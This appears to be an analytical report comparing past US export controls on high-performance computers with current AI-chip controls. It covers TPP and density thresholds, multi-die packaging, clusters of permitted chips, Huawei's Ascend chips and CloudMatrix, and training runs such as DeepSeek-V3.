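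The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined the basis for this decision in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). The report describes a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. The researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that the same would be true of 7,000-MTOPS computers by 1997.

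The lower bound of controllability is the performance level below which a government can't realistically keep computers from a determined buyer. A threshold below this bound restricts few of the buyers it targets, but still burdens honest exporters with paperwork. The bound rises as technology spreads, so a fixed threshold that starts above it can end up below it.

The Stanford study used six factors to judge whether a computer was controllable:

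- its performance
- how easily the owner could upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units the manufacturer sold
- whether it sold them directly or through resellers
- the price of an entry-level system

The researchers also reasoned that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, because by then the first buyers would be replacing their machines and the manufacturer would lose track of the old ones.

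GAO thought the evidence for all this was thin. The study said the cost of stopping leaks had become intolerable, but did not estimate it. It also gave only vague limits for its six factors, for example putting the point at which units become hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO surveyed foreign suppliers itself and found evidence against the study's case. American companies dominated the market abroad, Japanese, German and British manufacturers were subject to similar controls, and the machines built in Russia, China and India appeared to have limited capabilities. GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

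GAO had good grounds to criticise the evidence, but the Stanford researchers were right about the direction of change. Ordinary processors soon undermined the limit, regardless of foreign supercomputers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. By then, the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China would have covered many computers sold in ordinary shops.

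As computers improved, US officials repeatedly raised the threshold. In August 2000, they set it at 28,000 MTOPS for both civilian and military buyers in the group of countries that included China. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explains how they chose the number. The computer industry told them what it would be selling within about six months, including an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, and they set the limit just above that.

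The threshold therefore followed the market more closely than it followed military needs. GAO noted that an earlier study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress justifying the new limit discussed only 22 applications. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines with performance between the previous civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

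After further increases, by December 2003 a computer of up to 190,000 MTOPS no longer needed a licence except for embargoed and sanctioned destinations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The limit for a civilian buyer in China was then 27 times the January 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS, having doubled about every 1.7 years on average. Nvidia's chips have improved at a similar pace. A forecast that assumed the 1996 limit would stay fixed would have predicted a growing restriction that never took place.

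### Clusters and the formula of 2006

The rising thresholds applied to individual computers, but a buyer could connect many computers that needed no licence. In May 1999, a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts that scored up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. The figure was ten times the 1996 limit and two and a half times the limit introduced in August 2000. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

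The Livermore laboratory estimated that clustering computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and said that universities around the world taught the necessary programming. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries to which the limit applied.

But clusters did not replace supercomputers for every purpose. According to the Livermore analysis, they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos said a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand without a manufacturer's software. Some problems could not be divided into parts, and some battlefield applications needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them. GAO also warned against estimating a cluster's score by multiplying one machine's score by the number of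 machines, since this ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. A cluster could easily exceed the limit on paper, as the 70,000 figure shows, but it was less useful for many jobs than a single computer with the same score.

Two of the 12 alternatives GAO listed would have moved the threshold automatically. One would have tied it to a multiple of the performance of processors already in mass production, with a review every six months. The other would have required a licence for any computer fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful systems. If the threshold rises as fast as the performance of the best machine, the gap between them stays the same instead of widening. The main objection, which a government official raised with GAO, was that an index based on sales had no connection to national security. Most of the 12 alternatives would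 not have addressed clusters.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old formula overstated the scientific performance of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, because it gave credit for operations on short numbers. It also failed to distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and which the government considered more important for national security. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), corrected both faults:

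APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. The weighted figure is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind. A computer made of vector processors therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and one made of other processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

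The Bureau of Industry and Security chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters on the list of the 500 fastest computers already offered similar performance, so the lower bound of controllability had become an explicit reason for the number. The new formula still did not control clusters. Under its notes, exporters were not to add up the scores of processors connected by a local area network, which is how people built clusters from ordinary computers. A buyer could import any number of machines below the limit and connect them after delivery. Controlling clusters was unrealistic because the parts were on sale everywhere, but leaving them out meant that the rule now covered only specialised computers. The limit was also another fixed number, while the performance of computers on the market kept rising.

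APP would also be a poor measure of AI chips. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is with shorter ones, and AI developers mostly use short numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia gave the B300 very little 64-bit capacity, presumably to make room for lower precisions. TPP therefore had to count operations on short numbers again, after the 2006 formula had removed them.

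### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

The older supercomputer controls failed for reasons that could also apply to AI chips. Both sets of rules score a single unit by its peak performance, but buyers can use many units together. Both also need regular revision. The president changed the supercomputer limits five times between 1993 and August 2000, and the AI limits have already changed substantially since 2022. A three-year projection from a fixed threshold therefore describes only the current rule, and buyers may face a different one by then.

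Ordinary products have also begun to reach the AI thresholds, as the RTX 4090 gaming chip did. If gaming chips keep improving and their limit stays at 4,800, it will cover more of them, including cheaper models. Officials would then have to choose between controlling mass-market goods and raising the limit. The same choice led them to raise the supercomputer limits repeatedly.

The conditions for successful control are easier to meet for AI chips, though not in every respect. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three premises that must hold for controls to work:

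1. Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved, or can be solved only in a severely degraded form, without high-performance computers.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue such problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

They concluded in 1998 that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few applications strongly satisfied all three premises at once.

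In nuclear weapons work, one of the first two premises can hold without the other. An Energy Department study cited by GAO found that the value of a faster computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on data from past nuclear tests. China stood to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned testing. A country just starting a nuclear programme would gain little, since it could design simple weapons on personal computers. The first premise is stronger for AI, because training a leading model requires an enormous number of operations. China's AI companies clearly satisfy the second, and disagreement about chip caps is mostly about the third.

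AI chips are easier to control than 1990s computers in one respect, because a buyer can't assemble an equivalent system from uncontrolled commodity parts. A cluster in 2000 used the same processors as office computers, which manufacturers produced by the tens of thousands each month. Today's largest AI clusters use specialised chips, and Nvidia supplies more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AMD has narrowed the performance gap and in 2025 overtook Nvidia by 12% at 16 bits, but it is also an American company subject to the same rules. Buyers can still combine large numbers of weaker permitted chips, a separate problem covered in the section on clusters.

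Memory is another difference. In 2000, officials rejected the idea of controlling the equipment that links computers into clusters because factories all over the world made it. Data-centre AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in short supply, and American rules generally restrict exports of the generations after HBM2, an eight-year-old standard. Gaming chips mostly use cheaper and slower memory, so a company that wanted to copy a leading AI chip would need scarce memory as well as a good processor. This constraint may not last, because Chinese manufacturers already make HBM2 and have announced plans to ship the next major generation, HBM3, by 2026.

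Some of the Stanford study's six factors favour the buyer more than they did in the 1990s. AI chips are much smaller than supercomputers, and manufacturers sell far more of them. The specialised supercomputers that a Defense Department official preferred to target in 2000 had a market of about 300 machines a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. If units become hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand, as the Stanford researchers thought, AI chips passed that point long ago. Even in the smaller supercomputer market, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers after the government relaxed the limits in 1996.

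Del Sozzo and colleagues argue more broadly that export controls rarely stop the spread of technology for long. Their main example is Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but failed to prevent rival industries from growing in the United States and continental Europe. The example is more relevant to the eventual outcome than to a forecast of AI progress over the next three or five years. A control that fails in the long run may still cause a large delay, and the textile case can't be used to estimate how long that delay would be for chips.

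### Chinese chips against the American thresholds

A Chinese chip that exceeds the American threshold weakens the cap even if no American chip gets past export controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best AI chip made in China and say the H200 is only marginally more powerful in computing performance, memory size and memory bandwidth. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 910C must be well above the 2,400 that the H20 was designed to stay under. Even with half the H200's TPP, the 910C would score about 7,900, more than three times the H20's score and above the stricter limit of 4,800.

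Del Sozzo and colleagues state that their gaps assume effective controls and no comparable chips from companies outside the American rules. The second assumption fails for the H20 because of the 910C. A Chinese company that could get a 910C would not have faced a gap of 23.6 on each chip. If the 910C has half the H200's TPP, which is a cautious assumption, the B300 would lead it by a factor of about 7 at 4 bits or 4.5 at 8 bits. If the 910C is nearly as good as the H200, that factor falls towards 3.54 or 2.27.

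Permitting the H200 therefore improved the best single chip available in China by less than the drop from 23.6 to 3.54 suggests. It could have a larger effect on the number of chips available, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues see this as the main reason H200 sales could help China build large AI models. If companies can't buy enough of a chip, it raises the lower bound of controllability less than its specifications imply, so a threshold can remain a real restriction for some time after a foreign chip passes it.

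The January 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP is still above the 910C's performance, since the 910C is less powerful than the H200, which is well below the limit. How long this remains true depends on Chinese designers and factories. If the best Chinese chip had half the H200's TPP and doubled in performance every 1.43 years, it would reach 21,000 in about two years. If it already matched the H200, it would take about seven months. Both calculations assume Nvidia's rate of improvement, which may well be too fast for companies with limited access to advanced manufacturing and memory. They also ignore software, where Nvidia's long lead can make its chips more useful than rival chips with the same TPP.

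## Several dies in one package

A chip company can raise TPP without improving its transistors by putting more silicon into the package. Nvidia did this with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, and Huawei did it with the Ascend 910C. Whether a cap limits this depends on what officials count as one chip and on whether a buyer can import small dies that need no licence and join them afterwards.

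### Why companies join dies

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can expose measures about 26 by 33 millimetres, or roughly 850 square millimetres, and an ordinary die can't be bigger than that. The H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, is nearly at the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues say Nvidia switched to two dies with Blackwell in 2024 because of this limit. The B300's two dies total about 1,600 square millimetres, so each is about as big as the H100's.

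Yield, the share of dies that work, gives companies another reason. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there is one defect per 1,000 square millimetres. About 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies would then be free of defects, compared with 67% of dies half that size. If the manufacturer tests dies before joining them, it would use about 1,780 square millimetres of wafer for each good large die, but only about 1,190 for a good pair of small ones. Blackwell gains nothing here over the H100 because its dies are full-sized, but a designer who splits one large die into several does.

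Joined dies also need a fast link, or they behave like separate chips. In the 2010s Nvidia sold boards with more than one GPU die, such as the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues call the switch between those dies relatively slow. Blackwell connects its two dies with a dedicated interface, which Nvidia rates at 10 terabytes per second, about 11 times the H100's NVLink rate. Software can therefore use the two dies as one processor.

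Huawei's Ascend 910C also joins two processor dies, partly to make up for older manufacturing. Each die is slower than one of Nvidia's, but adding a second raises the chip's total performance without a better manufacturing process.

### What counts as one chip

TPP covers a whole integrated circuit, so a company can't avoid the threshold by building a powerful chip from dies that are each below it. Export law defines "integrated circuit" broadly, and according to CSET, the term includes several packages bonded to the same circuit board. Since October 2022, companies have therefore had to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board.

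The applicable die area is also a sum, over all the logic dies with non-planar transistors. For a package with N identical dies, each with a TPP of T and an area of A:

TPP = N × T

density = (N × T) ÷ (N × A) = T ÷ A

Joining N identical dies multiplies TPP by N and leaves the density unchanged. For example, a die with a TPP of 1,000 and an area of 100 square millimetres has a density of 10. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a company could freely sell packages of four, with a TPP of 4,000. Under the density test, even a package of two is controlled, because its TPP of 2,000 is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. A single die would still be outside 3A090, because its TPP is below 1,600.

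Press reports in 2025 described Nvidia's proposed B30A as a chip for China with one Blackwell die instead of the B300's two. Removing a die would halve the TPP from 60,000 to about 30,000 but leave the density at about 38. The B30A would therefore still be in 3A090.a, and its TPP would be above the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Without the B300's extra 4-bit capacity, its TPP would be about 20,000, just below that limit, but it still would not qualify for that review because it was not on sale when the policy began.

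Exporters do not add scores together above the level of the board to decide whether a chip is controlled. A licence applicant does have to report the aggregate TPP of all the integrated circuits in each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. But that total is only information for the application, and the thresholds in 3A090 still apply to each integrated circuit. Even modules on the same board may be scored separately. Nvidia sold the H20 in servers that hold eight modules on a shared baseboard, and eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944. Apparently each module counted as a separate chip, perhaps because the modules plug into the baseboard rather than being permanently bonded to it.

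### How much silicon it takes to avoid both tests

Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, predicted that Nvidia could not design another chip to get around the 2023 rule. They wrote that even adding blank silicon to lower the density would fail because the regulation accounted for it. The rule's definition of die area only partly supports them. A separate piece of blank silicon doesn't count towards the area because it is not a logic die. Dies with older, planar transistors don't count either, so adding them wouldn't lower the density. But the switched-off parts of a modern logic die do count, as they did for the H20.

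The prediction was more accurate about arithmetic speed. Patel and colleagues said Nvidia would basically have to go back to the V100, a chip from 2017. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000, and the H20's is only 18% higher.

To stay outside both tests, a designer needs enough logic area to keep the density below the threshold:

minimum area = TPP ÷ density threshold

The density threshold is 3.2 for a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, and 1.6 for a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. The table shows the result for several values of TPP, assuming no die is larger than 850 square millimetres.

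| TPP | Minimum logic area (mm²) | Dies needed | TPP per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 1,600 | none | 1 | 1,600 |
| just under 2,400 | 750 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 2,400 | 1,500 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,600 | 2,250 | 3 | 1,200 |
| just under 4,800 | 3,000 | 4 | 1,200 |

The stricter density threshold starts to apply at a TPP of 2,400 and doubles the required area, so a chip at that point needs a second die.

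A four-die chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would be a poor use of silicon. It would have only 30% of an H100's TPP, and the same 3,000 square millimetres could make four separate chips like the H20, with a combined TPP of almost 9,600. The buyer would give up half the arithmetic performance for faster links between the dies.

Yield and assembly add to the cost. At the defect rate assumed earlier, only 47% of 750-square-millimetre dies would be perfect, so making four perfect dies would take about 6,350 square millimetres of wafer. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a designer who plans to switch off most of the arithmetic units can switch off the faulty ones. But a mistake when joining the dies could ruin all four.

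The effect on power is harder to predict. Sending data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one, and idle circuits leak current unless the chip cuts off their supply. But arithmetic units use less energy per operation when they run slowly, and a designer with spare silicon can add more units to make up for the lower speed.

Joining dies can at most double the TPP of the best unlicensed data-centre chip, from 2,400 to 4,800, using four times the silicon. Beyond 4,800, extra area doesn't help, because the first test in 3A090.a doesn't depend on density. A four-die package might still appeal to a company that wanted room for more stacks of memory, which doesn't count towards either test. The government could then stop its sale with a letter to the manufacturer, as it did with the H20.

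### Dies joined after export

The calculation requires the exporter to know what the finished package will contain, but a foundry that ships bare dies may not know. A customer could order dies with a TPP of 1,500 each, below every threshold, and have another company join four of them into a chip with a TPP of 6,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a similar scheme in its January 2025 rule. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, the threshold for an investigation at the time, and pay a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeded the performance thresholds. BIS added that even chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the performance thresholds. Contracts could also prevent a foundry from examining the customer's design file.

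This was the reason for the presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. The presumption covers dies made with non-planar transistors or with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. The transistor limits for overcoming it apply to the final package, not to each die. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion equals 300 square millimetres of silicon in the whole package. One 200-square-millimetre die would be below the limit, but two in one package would exceed it.

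A foundry therefore can't clear a bare die just by counting its transistors. It has to package the die itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, or rely on an approved packaging company. The Bureau of Industry and Security initially approved 24 such companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

The other way to overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also created a temporary category of authorised designers for companies it had not yet vetted. These companies must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups that BIS considers lower-risk, and can't have a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their orders, which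 the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The accompanying questionnaire covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination, or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

After 31 December 2026, a designer has to apply for approval and keeps its authorised status for only 180 days after applying. This change was due in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed it.

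Until November 2026, a designer that was neither approved nor authorised, such as a Chinese company, could still have an approved firm package a small advanced chip and confirm that its transistor count was below the limit. National Law Review (2026) reports that the November rule removed this option for designers based in countries where advanced chips already needed a licence, or owned by companies based there. The change also covers designers in the five countries the rule added, including Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies cannot become approved or authorised, so foundries now seem to need a licence to send them even small chips made with advanced processes.

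The November rule also requires a licence for any destination when a foundry or packaging company ships a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. This can affect friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli companies can't become authorised designers, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BIS has made it harder to hide a large chip behind small dies, but companies that had no such plan now need more licences.

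BIS also restricts some of the tools for joining dies. The January 2025 rule lists software for designing multi-die packages and simulating the dies and package together. In 2023, Patel and colleagues complained that the controls left out important packaging technologies, including through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through a die. The 2025 list includes machines for etching these vias. Neither these tool controls nor the foundry rules apply to a package assembled in China from Chinese dies with tools already in the country.

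### The dies that reached Huawei

Huawei obtained many of the dies for its Ascend chips from TSMC. In 2025, IFP, an American think tank, reported that Huawei had bought more than two million advanced dies through shell companies, violating American export controls. It estimated that TSMC had made more than three million dies for Chinese AI efforts in total, some of them legally. TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion.

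Each 910C needs two dies, so two million dies would be enough for about one million chips if none were lost in assembly. If a quarter of the packages failed, the total would be 750,000. IFP estimated that Huawei's stockpiles might allow around one million 910Cs. Each chip would also need HBM, and Huawei had stockpiled more than a year's supply before the United States restricted sales to China. These figures are all estimates, and the number of working chips could be lower.

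Each die in Huawei's 910C would be a controlled data-centre chip on its own, so Huawei did not need a loophole in how TPP is added up. Suppose the 910C had a TPP of only 7,900, half that of an H200. Each die would then contribute 3,950, and even at the maximum area of 850 square millimetres, its density would be about 4.6, well above the 1.6 allowed at that TPP. TSMC shipped the dies because shell companies concealed the buyer, so a better definition of a chip would not have stopped the sales. The rules on designers address the problem more directly, but they still depend on someone noticing that a customer has misrepresented itself.

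The episode also suggests that a 2023 estimate of Chinese chip production was too high for the years immediately after it. Patel and colleagues estimated that the advanced production lines of SMIC, China's leading foundry, were approaching 20,000 wafers a month, which they considered enough for millions of AI chips even if half the dies failed. If SMIC had been making that many chips for Huawei, Huawei would have had little reason to buy dies through shell companies. IFP also wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies could not yet make such dies or HBM at scale, although China may have expanded production since.

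### Whether older processes are good enough

A country that can't get advanced dies could try to design better chips with an older process. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that a chip specialised for AI and made with a 12-nanometre process can match Nvidia chips made at 7 or 5 nanometres. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones.

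The article first estimates how much performance comes from better transistors alone. It divides the time a chip spends on a job into three parts, limited by memory bandwidth (b), arithmetic (c) and delays (d):

speed-up = 1 ÷ (b/S_b + c/S_c + d/S_d)

Each S is the speed-up for that part of the work. For a language model, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time and delays take 10%, which leaves 26% for memory. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because the transistors are denser and quicker. Memory bandwidth stays the same, since it doesn't depend on the logic process. If delays fall by a factor of 2.6, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or about 2.9. The article contrasts this with the factor of eight traditionally expected from three generations of progress.

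This result depends on keeping memory bandwidth fixed. Companies usually add faster memory when they launch a faster processor, so the gap between real chips is larger. The figure of 2.9 is useful as an estimate of the transistors' contribution, but not as a forecast of how far a developer with old chips would fall behind.

The second part of *Defying Moore* compares two versions of a proposed 12-nanometre design, Galileo, with Nvidia's chips. One version, at 498 square millimetres, has about the same peak speed as the A100. In the article's model, it is 2.5 times as fast at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training, on average across a set of standard tests. The other version fills the article's maximum die area of 830 square millimetres. In the same model, it is 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training. The advantage comes mainly from moving data more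 efficiently, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting.

Nobody has built either version of Galileo. The article checks its formula for transistor gains against measured speeds on two Nvidia chips, but the Galileo results come from a simulation. The larger version did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model. The article attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which Galileo could adopt too. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the comparison covers only single-node training, whereas large models need clusters. The article acknowledges that new designs need software that can compete with Nvidia's.

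A specialised 12-nanometre chip would not help an American company avoid the cap. The smaller Galileo has a TPP of 5,184 and the larger one 9,440, so both would fall under 3A090.a. Their performance densities are about 10 and 11, higher than the A100's 6, even though they use an older generation of transistors. A foreign foundry couldn't freely make the chips for a Chinese customer, because 12 nanometres is advanced enough to trigger the presumption.

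The argument matters more for what Chinese factories could make by themselves. If the simulation is right, two of the larger dies in one package would have a peak of 1,180 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 990 trillion for the fastest H100. That package would need twice as much logic silicon as an H100 and about 700 watts of power, at the article's figure of 350 watts per chip. It would also need eight stacks of HBM2e, a type of memory that the United States generally restricts, and a fast link between the dies.

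## Many permitted chips in one cluster

A buyer who can't get a faster chip can buy more of the permitted ones and link them in a cluster. How many it takes depends on peak speed and on how much of that speed the chips deliver:

useful cluster performance = number of chips × peak performance × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach on a real job. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H20 at 148 trillion, so about 6.7 H20s match the peak speed of one H100. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s deliver about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, and so do 6,700 H20s. If the H20s instead reached 70%, as in the earlier illustration, about 3,800 would be enough. If communication in the larger cluster cut their utilisation to 30%, the buyer would need about 8,900. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether differences in utilisation will raise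 or lower the ratio of 6.7.

### What the extra chips cost

Higher power use is the easiest drawback to estimate. Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, so the 6.7 H20s needed to replace one H100 draw about 2,700 watts, nearly four times as much. The extra servers, switches and cooling use still more power. Each switch has a fixed number of ports, so a cluster that outgrows one layer of switches needs another layer above it, which adds optical cables and lengthens the delay on each message.

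Larger clusters also fail more often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Matching that cluster's peak performance would take about 110,000 H20s, which would stop about every 28 minutes at the same failure rate per chip. If each stop set training back ten minutes, the H100 cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the H20 cluster more than a third. Engineers can save the model's state more often and keep spare servers ready, so the actual loss would probably be smaller.

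Communication is harder to reduce to one number because it depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips. Large training runs usually combine several of the methods below. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to a few of them.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | Load on the links |
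|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or a share of one, and its own part of the data | Corrections to the weights, once per training step | Large but infrequent, and can overlap with arithmetic |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results, several times in every layer | Very heavy, so engineers usually keep it inside one server |
| Pipeline parallelism | A consecutive group of layers | The output of each group | Light, but chips wait while the pipeline fills and empties |
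| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to the experts and back | Heavy and uneven, often between servers |

Adding chips makes each method less efficient at some point. In a simple pipeline with p stages that works through m pieces of data per step, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

When a model is split into 16 pipeline stages and each batch into 64 pieces, chips spend 19% of their time waiting. With 32 stages, this rises to 33%. Data parallelism avoids this waiting, but each additional copy of the model needs its own data in every step. Beyond a certain amount of data per step, the model learns little more from each step, so extra chips speed up training by less than the computing power they add.

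Nvidia's redesigned chips for China pose different problems for these methods. The H800 has slower links, so it tends to wait for other chips. The H20 has plenty of link capacity for its low arithmetic speed, and its main disadvantage is that a buyer needs so many of them.

### DeepSeek-V3 and slower links

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The full run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about 57 days. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

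A common approximation puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

At their 16-bit peak, the H800s could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations during pre-training. Utilisation was therefore about 35%, slightly below the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for unrestricted H100s. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's utilisation a little, because DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high.

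DeepSeek reached this figure by designing the model and the software around the links. It avoided tensor parallelism, the method the NVLink cut would have slowed most. It used a 16-stage pipeline and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token could go to experts in at most four servers, which limited traffic on the slower network between servers. Exchanging tokens would still have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so the engineers wrote a schedule that did both at once and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

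The run is good evidence that a limit on link speed alone does little to stop a skilled developer from training a large model. It doesn't show that many slow chips can replace fast ones, because the H800 kept all the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. The published hours also exclude earlier research and failed experiments, and we can't tell from them what the same engineers would have done with better hardware. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, never money.

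### Hunyuan-Large and slower arithmetic

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, would be a better test of whether using more chips can make up for slower ones. It has 389 billion parameters, with 52 billion active for each token, and Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. The same approximation gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's total.

The evidence about the hardware is weaker. Based on the company's own reports, IFP says only that Tencent "may have used" H20s, and it notes that Tencent did not disclose how long the training took. IFP argues that the cluster was probably larger than American rules allowed. It estimates that Tencent would have had to use fewer than about 2,700 H20s to comply, and that training would then have taken at least four months.

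That estimate is easy to reproduce. At full speed, 2,700 H20s perform 4 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second and would finish the job in about 63 days. At 50% utilisation, they would take a little over four months. To finish in 57 days, as DeepSeek did, Tencent would have needed about 6,000 H20s at the same utilisation.

IFP considers a four-month training run unlikely, but its comparison with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't support that view. IFP says DeepSeek-V3 also took four months, though DeepSeek's own figures imply half that. If a competitive developer would accept four months, Tencent could have used a permitted cluster. Hunyuan-Large makes it plausible that a few thousand H20s can train a model of this size in a reasonable time, but it provides no evidence about a cluster of 100,000 chips, where failures and communication would matter far more.

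### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei applied the same idea to its own chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips into a single system by optical cable. The nearest Nvidia equivalent at the time was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the two systems using estimated power figures.

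| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10^15 | 180 × 10^15 | 1.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 560 | about 145 | 3.9 |

Each 910C has less than a third of a Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed, but the Huawei system is faster overall because it has more than five times as many chips. It uses about 2.3 times as much power per operation, which a country with abundant electricity may well accept.

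The links appear to work well. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), engineers from Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow measured a bandwidth loss of less than 3% when chips in different servers communicated. Training on Huawei's chips has been less efficient. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's account of training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, reports a utilisation of 30%.

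CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can match one Nvidia rack by using more chips and power. This is weak evidence about whole data centres, because an Nvidia customer can link hundreds of racks. CloudMatrix's peak performance equals that of only about 300 H100s, and DeepSeek's cluster was nearly seven times as powerful. Many of Huawei's dies came from TSMC, so CloudMatrix also doesn't show that China can make enough chips on its own.

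Huawei announced larger successors in September 2025. The Atlas 950, planned for the end of 2026, would join 8,192 chips with a combined peak of 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second. Huawei claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin packages, due the same year. By those figures, Huawei needs about 17 chips to match each Rubin package, compared with about three 910Cs for each Blackwell chip. The Atlas 960, planned for the end of 2027, would have 15,488 chips. These are Huawei's peak figures for announced products, and they don't show how much of that performance a customer could get when using 8,000 chips at once.

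### Training across several sites

A developer may be unable to put enough chips in one place because of limited power or a legal limit on each facility. It can split a training run between sites, but ordinary data parallelism works poorly over slow connections. Suppose the model has 72 billion parameters and the correction to each parameter takes 2 bytes. Each site then has to send 144 gigabytes after every step, which takes 19 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, while the step itself may take less than a minute.

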